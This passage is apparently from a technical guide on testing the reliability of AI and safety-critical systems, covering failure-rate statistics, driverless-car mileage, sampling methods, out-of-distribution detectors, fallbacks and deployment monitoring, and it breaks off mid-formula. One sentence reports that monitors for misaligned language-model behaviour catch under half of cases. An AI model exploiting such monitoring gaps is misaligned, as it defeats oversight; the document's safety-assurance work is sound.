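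Another idea is to build three versions of the software and use the majority answer. If each is wrong once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Testers can check each version's error rate with about 3 million trials, but they can't check that the errors are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. That is more than 300 times as often as independence would predict, but a hundred years of testing would probably not include a joint failure.

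There is also evidence, at failure rates high enough to test, that separately written programs don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Learned models don't look any more independent, since 15 of the 18 language models that tried one group of easy questions failed the same question.

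Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. People could accept less demanding targets for life-critical software, or stop expecting experiments to confirm that the software meets its targets.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

Driverless cars have the less extreme target of being at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate comparable rates with 95% confidence.

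| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Actual rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

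The second row needs a different calculation, because it measures a failure rate instead of only putting a limit on it. The uncertainty in a count of x failures is roughly √x, so a 95% margin is 1.96√x. For that to be 20% of the count, x must be

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

At one death per 92 million miles, it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to reach 96 deaths. The mileage in the third row allows for a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to show it.

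Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Fleets are larger now, and at the same pace the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall would take less than four months for the first distance and about eleven and a half years for the second. Real taxis don't drive non-stop, so they would take longer. Most of these miles would also be driven with passengers on board, so the decision to carry passengers would have to be made before the evidence was available.

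A large company could drive the miles listed in the injury and crash columns. Those results wouldn't show that deaths are rare enough, because software may have fewer minor collisions than people do and still make a rare mistake at high speed. The human rates used for comparison also change over time. American traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Human crash counts can also be too low, since one estimate is that 60% of crashes go unreported. The human figures also have to come from roads similar to those the company's cars drive on.

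### When 3,000 trials are really 30

The simple formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the robot's testers run 30 parcels 100 times each, for 3,000 trials without a failure. If the robot nearly always handles a given parcel the same way, they have only 30 trials' worth of evidence and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Testing more parcels with fewer repeats of each would have given them stronger evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by letting the chance of failure right after a failure differ from the usual chance.

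The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly, the count restarts after every update, so developers who retrain the robot after 2,000 trials without a failure can't just run 995 more. The new version may fail at something the old one could do.

Finally, the trials have to be a random sample of the conditions in use. For AI agents, often nobody knows what those conditions are. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) examined recorded agent runs and could not establish any limit on the risk of bad outcomes, because it had no description of the tasks the agents would meet in use and the runs came in clusters from the same tasks.

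In those records, the number of failures also depends on how a failure is defined. One rule required an agent to check its usage before refuelling. No agent broke the rule in the 181 runs where it applied, but in one run the agent checked the reading and then refuelled even though the reading indicated that it shouldn't. Counting only broken rules would classify that run as a success.

### Most failures can come from a few unusual inputs

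An ordinary test badly underestimates the failure rate if a system meets some unfamiliar conditions in use. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Inputs | Share of use | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Moderately shifted | 4.9% | 0.01 | 0.000490 |
| Far outside the training data | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.000300 |
| All | 100% | | 0.000885 |

The total failure rate is nearly nine times the rate on familiar inputs, and 89% of the failures come from 5% of the inputs. An ordinary test measures only the familiar rate of 0.0001, however many inputs it includes. Halving the failure rate on familiar inputs cuts the total by about 5%, while halving it on moderately shifted inputs cuts the total by 28%.

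Testers could draw a random sample from real use, which would include the unusual inputs in the right proportions. To see 96 failures they would need about 108,000 inputs, of which only about 108 would be far outside the training data. It is more efficient to sample by stratum, which means testing each group separately and then combining the results using their shares of use. For the most accurate total, the number of tests in each group should be proportional to

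W · √(p(1 − p))

where W is the group's share of use and p is its failure rate. In this example, about 17,300 familiar inputs, 8,900 moderately shifted ones and 830 far-outside ones would give the same accuracy as the random sample. That is 27,000 tests, a quarter as many. The testers don't know the failure rates beforehand, so they would need a small trial run to get rough values.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets a minimum for each group of driving scenarios that doesn't depend on such guesses. To measure the success rate to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, a tester needs at least

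n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. For a margin of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, that is 738 tests. To have all of 100 groups within the margin at once, the tester should divide δ by 100, which raises the number to about 1,660 per group. The method then adds tests in the high-risk groups. A 5-point margin will reveal that a car handles one kind of junction badly, but it is far too coarse for a failure rate of one in 10,000.

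Each condition's share of use is often harder to find than its failure rate. If far-outside inputs make up 0.5% of use instead of 0.1%, the total in the example more than doubles. Measuring a share of 0.1% to within 20% of its true value requires sorting about 96,000 real inputs into groups. Sorting them takes less work than testing them all, but the shares change with the season and the customer. And no one can measure the share of a condition that isn't on the list, such as the school tour with foil balloons.

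Rarer conditions matter more when the target is stricter. If the robot may fail once in a thousand uses, its makers can ignore a condition that occurs once in 100,000 uses. But if it may fail only once in a million uses, failing in a tenth of the cases where that condition occurs is enough to reach the limit.

### Lohn's proposal for failure rates at each distance

Lohn argued in 2020 that safety levels should take unfamiliar inputs into account, but the best image classifiers of the time were too unreliable even on familiar ones. Their first guess was right for somewhat under 90% of pictures, and the right label was among their top five guesses for well over 90%. To meet aviation's most lenient hourly failure rate, they could classify only one picture every ten hours if the top five guesses counted, or one every hundred hours if only the first did, instead of ten a second. Lohn therefore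 considered reliability a more pressing problem than testing.

To see how accuracy falls outside familiar conditions, he altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, each at ten strengths. These included blur, noise, darkening, brightening and patches that hid part of the picture. He ran five standard networks on the altered pictures without retraining them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually. Under one kind of blur, it fell steadily and then levelled off far above guessing. All five networks did worse when many small patches covered the picture than when one large patch hid the same area, which suggests that falling snow could reduce accuracy more than a leaf on the lens.

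The networks also had different weaknesses. Two performed comparatively well under changes in brightness, and another two under noise. A buyer therefore could not have used a single "robustness" ranking to choose a network for use at night.

Lohn also compared published results for a speech recogniser called Deep Speech 2 with those of human transcribers. The table gives the percentage of words each got wrong.

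| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reading | 5.15 | 5.83 |
| Indian accents | 22.89 | 22.15 |
| European accents | 18.44 | 12.76 |
| Real background noise | 21.59 | 11.84 |

People also made more mistakes on the harder recordings, though noise hurt the software more.

These figures are outdated because the networks are from about 2014 to 2016, and later models handle damaged pictures much better. The experiment also used too few pictures to measure rare failures, since even a perfect score on 1,000 pictures only shows that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The failures that matter most could rise suddenly even while average accuracy falls gradually.

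Under his proposal, which doesn't depend on the old models, certifiers would sort conditions into groups by their distance from the training data, estimate how often each group occurs and set a maximum failure rate for each. He suggested five groups, from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution. The distance could be a mathematical measure or a judgement, like a car engineer's ratings of severity and exposure.

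Take the invented shares of use again, and suppose the system may fail once in 10,000 uses overall. If the certifier gives each group a third of this allowance, the requirements are:

| Inputs | Share of use | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 0.000035 | About 85,400 |
| Moderately shifted | 4.9% | 0.00068 | About 4,400 |
| Far outside | 0.1% | 0.033 | 89 |

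The total is about 90,000 trials, three times as many as for a clean random sample from real use. Dividing the allowance less evenly would reduce this to about 45,000. The extra trials give the certifier a separate limit for each group, which stays valid when the groups' shares change. If a customer has ten times as many far-outside inputs, the certifier can recalculate the overall limit without new tests.

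The last row requires only 89 trials without a failure, and these would show whether a system meets the requirement where it is weakest, so it makes sense to run them first. They are hard to choose because they have to represent everything far outside the training data. As the traffic forecasts showed, distance from the training data can be a poor guide to how much damage a condition does, so two conditions at the same distance may need separate rows.

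### Testing rare dangers more often than they occur

Importance sampling is a way to measure a rare failure rate with fewer tests. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes how the tester makes dangerous situations more common in a simulator, then corrects for this by multiplying each result by the situation's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose that once in 10,000 trips, another robot cuts in front of the warehouse robot on a wet floor, and the warehouse robot crashes one time in five when this happens. Crashes from this cause then happen once in 50,000 trips, and seeing 96 of them would take 4.8 million ordinary trips. Instead, the tester makes half of the simulated trips include a wet floor and another robot cutting in. To correct for this, each trip in that half gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 770 simulated trips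 are then enough to estimate the crash rate to within 20%.

The weights turn the results into a failure rate, which a search for the single worst case doesn't provide. But the method saves trips only if the tester knows where the danger is. The other 385 simulated trips are ordinary, and if all of them go well, they show only that the crash rate on ordinary trips is below about 0.8%. If the robot also crashes on one ordinary trip in 100,000, the tester will almost certainly miss it, even though it would raise the true overall crash rate by half.

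The weights also have to be right. If robots cut in on wet floors once in 1,000 trips, but the weights are based on once in 10,000, the estimate will be ten times too low, and running more simulated trips won't correct it.

Traffic can move in too many combinations for a person to pick out the dangerous ones by hand. In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning, which trains the simulated traffic on the few moments that matter for safety, because almost nothing goes wrong in normal traffic and ordinary training therefore achieves very little. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses a version of this method to adapt the traffic to the car under test. Testers start with a simple stand-in for the car, and the program learns where the real car behaves differently in critical situations. Testing this way was more efficient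 than using normal simulated traffic or traffic that hadn't been adapted to the car.

A simulator can give a precise estimate of a robot's failure rate that is wrong for the real robot if the simulation doesn't match reality. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) includes this gap as a separate source of error. The tester runs some of the same scenarios in simulation and in the real world, measures the difference, and corrects the estimate where the gap is large. This still takes real tests, but far fewer than estimating the failure rate from real tests alone.

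A related method divides a rare failure into stages. Suppose the warehouse's refund agent pays the wrong customer only if it skips the order check (one case in 100), then accepts a mismatched parcel (one in 50), and then pays without asking anyone (one in 20). Multiplying these rates gives one wrong payment in 100,000 runs. Testers would need 9.6 million full runs to see 96 wrong payments. If they can save the agent's state and restart it at each stage, they can use about 16,000 partial runs to measure each stage's rate to within 20%, and the overall failure rate to within about 35%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* applies this method to AI agents.

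The estimate is too low if the agent can make the same bad payment another way, such as through a duplicate request that bypasses the order check. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* notes that testers can't use the method on stored records, because they can't restart a recorded agent halfway through.

### Using what engineers already know

The clean-trial formula requires as much testing for a car with a carefully checked emergency brake as for one built in a hurry. Bayesian methods can take the earlier checks into account. The assessor states how likely different failure rates are before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. The formula for test driving in the car standard ISO 21448 has a Bayesian basis, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

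The starting probabilities, called the prior, can decide the answer when the test has few failures or none. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask assessors for only the part they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then assumes the least favourable prior that fits the statement. For a test without failures, this leads to roughly

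n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Here ε is the failure rate the designers aimed for, θ is the assessor's confidence before testing that the car achieves it, and p is the rate the test should demonstrate. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it.

| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
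| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The middle row follows from the same formula and nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles. The saving therefore comes entirely from the earlier evidence, which someone has to check as carefully as the driving record. Zhao and colleagues suggest this evidence could come from a simple backup system, separate from the learned parts, that engineers can verify by conventional means. Starting at 90% is much harder to justify for a refund agent with no such backup. Butler and Finelli's objection still applies, because the design goal here is one death in about 9 billion miles, which nobody could confirm by testing.

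A strong prior can also increase the amount of testing needed once deaths occur. To show a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, the conventional calculation needs about 5 billion miles, but the conservative Bayesian one needs 79 billion, even with 90% confidence at the start. This is because the prior allowed for a car that was either excellent or slightly too dangerous, and an excellent car would be very unlikely to cause 43 deaths.

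The same method can estimate how much evidence from one place counts in another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no more miles. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a software update. A 20% doubt about whether conditions are similar can therefore require more driving than the original claim did. Engineers could reduce the doubt by stress testing the car on whatever differs between the cities, which would probably cost less than driving 170 million miles.

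Poor records can also make assessors too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The monitor makes enough correct decisions for an assessor to reach 95% confidence, then makes one mistake. If the log records only a "failure", the assessor can regain the lost confidence after enough further successes. If it records a "false alarm", the most sceptical assessor may never regain it, because that assessor could have believed that a good monitor never raises false alarms.

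Few real assessors would be so extreme, and the problem goes away if they assume that even a good monitor occasionally makes each kind of mistake. Even then, they sometimes need more successes than they would calculate from the vague log. Less information can therefore make a system look safer, and Salako and Muhammad warn that even a calculation meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic with vague data. Companies can avoid this by recording the type of each failure, the conditions and the software version while the evidence is fresh.

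These methods can also guide a gradual release. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with limited use of its cars and expands as they accumulate safe driving. At each stage, the calculation gives a cautious estimate of the chance that the cars will get through the next period without a failure. This keeps the early risk small, but it makes the people on the road part of the test.

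## What protects a system in conditions that no test covered?

A car that has driven 275 million miles without a death will still meet something it didn't encounter in those miles. As *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can list every driving situation. Developers therefore add safeguards that don't depend on knowing exactly what will go wrong. The warehouse robot might have a rule that keeps it off wet floors, a detector for unfamiliar images, a way to stop, a second sensor and a worker to call. Each safeguard needs something to trigger it and can fail in its own way, so each needs its own tests.

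### Limits on where the system works

The simplest safeguard is a rule that keeps a system inside its operating domain. When a moisture sensor by the loading door reads "wet", the robot takes another route. This protects people from every mistake the robot might have made on the wet floor, including ones nobody thought of. The rule is also simple enough for engineers to read and check, unlike a neural network.

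The rule works only for conditions that are measured. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They limited its operating domain to clear daylight, good weather and a certain range of aircraft positions and angles. The monitor checked only the positions and angles, because the pictures came without weather data. Even by those checks alone, only 64% of the original training pictures fell inside the limits.

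*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks the safeguard into steps for automated trucks that drive between depots. A truck must measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside its limits, and then carry out a manoeuvre that reduces the risk. The paper suggests tracking how often a truck fails to detect snowfall, which requires a separate record of when it snowed. Before release, testers can push each measured condition across its limit, slowly and suddenly, and repeat the test with the sensor broken.

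Limits don't help with conditions inside the domain that the model covers badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also describes this gap. The school tour with foil balloons, for example, could come down a dry, well-lit aisle while every sensor reads normal.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A detector calculates a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. One common score is the network's confidence in its top answer. Suppose the robot's network sorts parcels into cartons, bags and tubes. For a clear picture of a carton, it might give probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1%, so the score is 96%. For a picture of a foil balloon, it might give 50%, 40% and 10%. With a threshold of 80%, the robot accepts the first picture and flags the second.

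Developers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass and the other 5% cause false alarms. They can lower the threshold until only 1% cause false alarms, but then more unfamiliar pictures pass too. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured this trade-off for 22 detectors, using networks that sort foods such as almonds and wheat. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar pictures that two of the detectors missed.

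| Unfamiliar items | Top confidence, 5% false alarms | Top confidence, 1% false alarms | Best detector, 5% false alarms | Best detector, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 68.8 | 87.8 | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| Non-food, such as glass and stones | 60.7 | 82.5 | 19.8 | 36.9 |
| Unrelated photographs | 57.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best detector, GRAM, compares activity inside the network with the activity that training pictures produce. It caught every unrelated photograph, but in one almond-sorting test at a 5% false alarm rate, it let through 57.6% of cigarette butts.

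False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar items are rare. Suppose one parcel in 1,000 is unlike anything in the robot's training data, and the robot's detector does as well as GRAM did on other foods. If the threshold is set so that 1% of familiar parcels trigger an alarm, 100,000 parcels would produce about 45 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A worker would have to check about 23 alarms to find one unfamiliar parcel. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore alerts.

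Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors measure the wrong thing. A network's highest confidence score reflects how easily it can choose between the categories it knows. Its probabilities must add up to 100% even if no category fits, so a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. A familiar picture that contains two objects can also get a low score and cause a false alarm.

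Detectors that measure distance from the training data have a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, and a distance-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar pictures barely better than chance.

An extra category for "something else" can catch some unfamiliar inputs but miss others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. Larger models with more training data do better, though even the largest one Li and colleagues tested represented some unfamiliar pictures in the same way as familiar ones.

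Training a network to give low confidence on unfamiliar things can also make it less robust. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, this training cut accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%. A hospital that wants its classifier to work with a new scanner gains little from a detector that flags every image from that scanner.

Monitors for language models also miss many failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested ways to catch misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar situations. At a 1% false alarm rate, a monitoring model caught 38.8% of cases on its own and 44.8% with two added detectors for unfamiliar inputs.

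Some detectors for robots try to predict failure instead of unfamiliarity. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, studied one that estimates the risk of failure from activity inside the robot's model. Its thresholds came from runs in familiar conditions and became unreliable when conditions changed. Adding runs with clutter and reworded instructions to the data for both training and thresholds improved the results in all four set-ups. On a real arm running the π0 model, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73, because most of that robot's runs failed. The improved detector beat such an alarm in the other three set-ups.

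Combining detectors can help if they catch different failures, as Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA-FAIL* for two robot-failure detectors.

A detector needs stress tests as much as the model it monitors. Testers should try it on kinds of anomaly that its developers never saw, at the threshold it will have in use. The threshold matters because the detector that ranks inputs best overall may not give the fewest false alarms or the quickest warning, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) shows. Developers also have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one image network that differed only in their training. A version's accuracy was a poor guide to how well detectors worked on it, and many detectors did worse when the training departed from the standard recipe.

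### Do the alarms make the system's answers more reliable?

Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway network. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain. The second checked for images with unusual brightness, saturation or detail, and the third checked for unusual activity inside the network.

On 2,212 test pictures, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. With all three monitors, wrong answers got through on 10.5% of the pictures, but the monitors also rejected correct answers on 31.1%. They accepted 59.2% of the pictures, and the network was wrong on 17.7% of those, so a pilot could trust an accepted answer only slightly more than an unmonitored one. Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from giving fewer answers, since rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have let through wrong answers on 12.0%.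 Used alone, the monitor for unusual pictures did no better than random rejection on this test (wrong answers got through on 16.1% of the pictures, against 16.3%).

The monitor was more useful when the researchers damaged the pictures. Under the heaviest visual noise, the network was wrong 81.6% of the time, and the monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture. That is safe only if the aircraft has another way to find the runway. Dario and colleagues used deliberately simple monitors and a strict standard for a correct answer, but they also conclude that the monitors reject too many pictures for safety-critical use.

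### When there is no safe place to stop

After an alarm, the system needs something safe to do. The warehouse robot can usually stop in the aisle, but a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a wet road with friction 0.4 needs 115 metres to stop, not counting any delay before it brakes. If its detector flags something strange 60 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time. It must either swerve or stay in its lane, based on the same camera image that caused the alarm.

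Lohn argued in 2020 that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough for many highly automated systems. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. It might rely more on radar, if the radar still works, but it can't choose to do nothing. Testers therefore have to measure how well the car performs on unfamiliar inputs as well as how often it recognises them.

Slowing down early can give the car a safe option. At half the speed, its stopping distance falls to a quarter, or 29 metres, so it could stop before reaching the strange object. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that restrict a car's behaviour as it nears the edge of its operating domain, before its performance becomes unsafe. This works when conditions worsen gradually, as in thickening fog, but not when a hazard appears suddenly, such as a mattress falling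 off a lorry.

A minimal risk condition is the state that a car should reach after a problem. The car is usually stationary, but where it stops matters. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, while the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings. The fallback therefore needs working sensors of its own, at least until the car reaches the shoulder.

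A stop can also move the risk to other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of one San Francisco neighbourhood. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic. In another case, a sudden stop left a pedestrian pinned under a tyre. A test therefore can't count every stop as a success, though these reports don't show how often stopping does harm.

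Handing over to a person takes time. If a driver needs eight seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car at 30 m/s travels 240 metres. A remote operator is more useful once the car has stopped. *Automated vehicles* describes one who checks whether a car with a fault can still move from its lane to the shoulder. Testers should trigger the fallback in bad places, such as tunnels, and with the phone connection down. They should also trigger it in many cars at once, a need shown by the San Francisco power cut, and time the responses of people who weren't expecting an alarm.

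### When the backup fails too

Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera and a laser scanner, and either can stop it before it hits a worker. Each misses a worker once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same worker with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose a steam pipe bursts, which nobody included in the tests, and the steam blinds both sensors. Let q be the share of encounters that happen in steam, and r the rate at which each sensor misses workers the rest of the time. The probability that both miss is

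q + (1 − q) · r²

The table keeps each sensor's overall miss rate at one in 1,000 and changes only how often there is steam.

| Encounters in steam | Both sensors miss the worker |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |

Even if only one encounter in 100,000 happens in steam, the robot is eleven times as dangerous as we would calculate by multiplying the two sensors' failure rates. Testing each sensor separately would give the same result in every row. Car makers may build an ASIL D function from two ASIL B components, but only if the components are properly independent, as Lohn notes.

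The runway study includes a real example of a shared cause. The monitor inside the network caught about one error in five on the undamaged pictures, but only one in 17 under the heaviest noise, because the noise disrupted the network's internal activity, which was the monitor's only input. The monitor for unusual pictures didn't depend on the network, so it still worked under the noise, but it missed 85% of the errors under a medium blur like frosted glass.

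Testers can look for shared causes of failure by listing everything that both components depend on, such as power, clean air, a common mounting or the same training data, and then disturbing each dependency in turn while watching both components. An afternoon of testing with a steam machine would reveal the problem above. This method won't reveal a shared cause that nobody listed, so it also helps to choose a backup that works as differently as possible, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, which doesn't depend on a clear view through steam.

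### Releasing a system in stages

Deploying a few units first and adding more only after good results limits the harm from failures that every other safeguard misses. Lohn notes that this suits self-driving cars better than nuclear power plants, where a single failure could be catastrophic. Software companies similarly use "canary releases", in which a small share of users gets the new version first.

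A small release can reveal only problems caused by conditions that occur during it. If something unusual happens in a warehouse on one day in 300, a 20-day trial has a 6.5% chance of including it. Running the trial in ten warehouses raises the chance to 49%, provided the event occurs independently in each warehouse. If the event is a heatwave, using ten warehouses in the same city will raise the chance very little. The company should therefore choose sites that differ from each other, and decide in advance which failures will stop the expansion. It also needs to practise withdrawing the new version, since the old one may no longer work with an updated database.

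### Monitoring when the right answers come late or never

After release, the company has to notice if the system gets worse. This is hard when nobody knows the right answers yet. If the robot marks a fragile parcel as sturdy, the warehouse may only find out weeks later from a complaint, or never find out if the customer doesn't complain.

Companies often monitor a model's inputs, but the same change in the inputs can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls sharply, subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match users to their listening records and filled in zeros, which would not make them more likely to leave.

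Existing methods for estimating a model's current performance usually assume one of these causes. One gives more weight to past users who resemble today's, which assumes that the users have changed. Another matches today's altered records to past users and reuses those users' known outcomes, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

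| What really changed | Assume no change | Assume the users changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right. When both things had changed, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had.

Leest and colleagues reproduce the two changes separately. They start with older data for which the outcomes are known, then damage them the way system logs show the current data are damaged. For example, if matching now fails for half the users, they blank out the affected fields for half the old users. Next, they reweight the old users to resemble the current ones, using only fields that the fault didn't affect. The model's score on these altered data is the estimate of its current performance. To see how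 much repairing a fault would help, they rerun the test without it and compare the scores.

The combined method usually gave the best estimates. When the music service's records had missing data, the method's average error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change. For one measure of loan predictions with missing data, though, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

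In a simulated 12-week deployment, the correct answers arrived 37 days late. In week 6, profiles failed to load for many users, but fixing this would have helped little, while fixing a mix-up in payment types would have helped most. An engineer who prioritized the largest alerts could have repaired the wrong thing first. Leest and colleagues' method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of people leaving nearly doubled, and the researchers don't know the cause. The method can't detect a concept shift because it assumes that users who look the same in the unaffected fields still behave as they did before.

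The researchers also introduced the faults themselves, and in the main experiments they assumed that engineers had identified every one. A company that wants to use the method should first add known faults to a copy of its own data and check whether the estimates are right.

The warehouse should also check some of the robot's work, for example by having staff inspect 200 randomly chosen parcels a week. If the robot normally mishandles 1% of parcels and this rises to 5%, an alarm set at six errors would go off in about 94% of weeks, compared with fewer than 2% of normal weeks. Inspection can detect such a rise whatever its cause, including a concept shift, but it would almost never catch a fault that affects one parcel in 10,000.

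## How should the depth of stress testing rise with the stakes?

Inspecting 200 of a robot's parcels a week is probably enough if its worst possible mistake is sending a customer the wrong kettle, but it isn't enough if the robot can also drive over a packer's foot. More testing can take several forms. For example, running one test ten times as often costs about as much as running ten different tests, but it reveals different faults.

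### Eight ways to test more deeply

The depth of testing depends on how many conditions the testers try, how extreme those conditions are, how the testers combine them, how often they repeat each one, and how independent the testers are. Adding depth in each of these ways closes a different gap in the testing.

| Way to go deeper | Gap it closes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More factors | A change nobody tried, such as a different tape colour | Someone has to think of the factor and find a way to vary it |
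| Wider ranges | A sharp fall just beyond the tested range | Few extra runs, but the right answer gets harder to establish in extreme conditions |
| Combinations | Changes that do harm only together | With six factors at five levels, 25 runs per parcel for every pair and at least 125 for every set of three |
| Worst-case search | Bad spots between the chosen settings | A simulator, a definition of failure, and time to check that the failures are realistic |
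| More repeats | Failures that happen only some of the time | Four times as many runs to halve the margin of error |
| Independent testers | The developers' blind spots and wishful thinking | Fees, access to the system, and time for newcomers to learn how it works |
| Real-world trials | Differences between the simulator and the world | Slow and expensive, and they can put people at risk |
| Retesting after changes | Faults that arrive with an update or a new supplier | Most of the original cost, every time |

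A team with a limited budget has to choose between testing more conditions and repeating each one more often. Suppose it can do 1,000 runs and has a list of 40 conditions, one of which sometimes makes the robot fail. It can test all 40 conditions 25 times each, or pick ten at random and test each 100 times. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate in the bad condition | 40 conditions, 25 runs each | 10 conditions, 100 runs each |
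|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 25% |
| 2% | 40% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

In every row, spreading the runs across conditions is better than repeating them, or about equal, for finding a fault. Repeats matter more for setting an upper limit on the estimated failure rate. After 25 runs without a failure in one condition, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than 11% of the time there. After 100 such runs, the figure is 3%. It therefore makes sense to test broadly first, then repeat the conditions where a failure would do the most harm.

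More runs can't replace independent testers. Developers who didn't think of crouching workers when they collected training pictures probably won't think of them when they write the test. An outside team will overlook things too, but different things, and its members have less to lose if the release is delayed.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning an agent's tests at regular intervals, because companies move databases, update tools and revise documents. These changes can make an agent less reliable even if nobody has changed the agent itself.

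### What raises the stakes

A rough formula connects most of the things that make a failure matter. The harm to expect in a year is

N · p · (1 − c) · h

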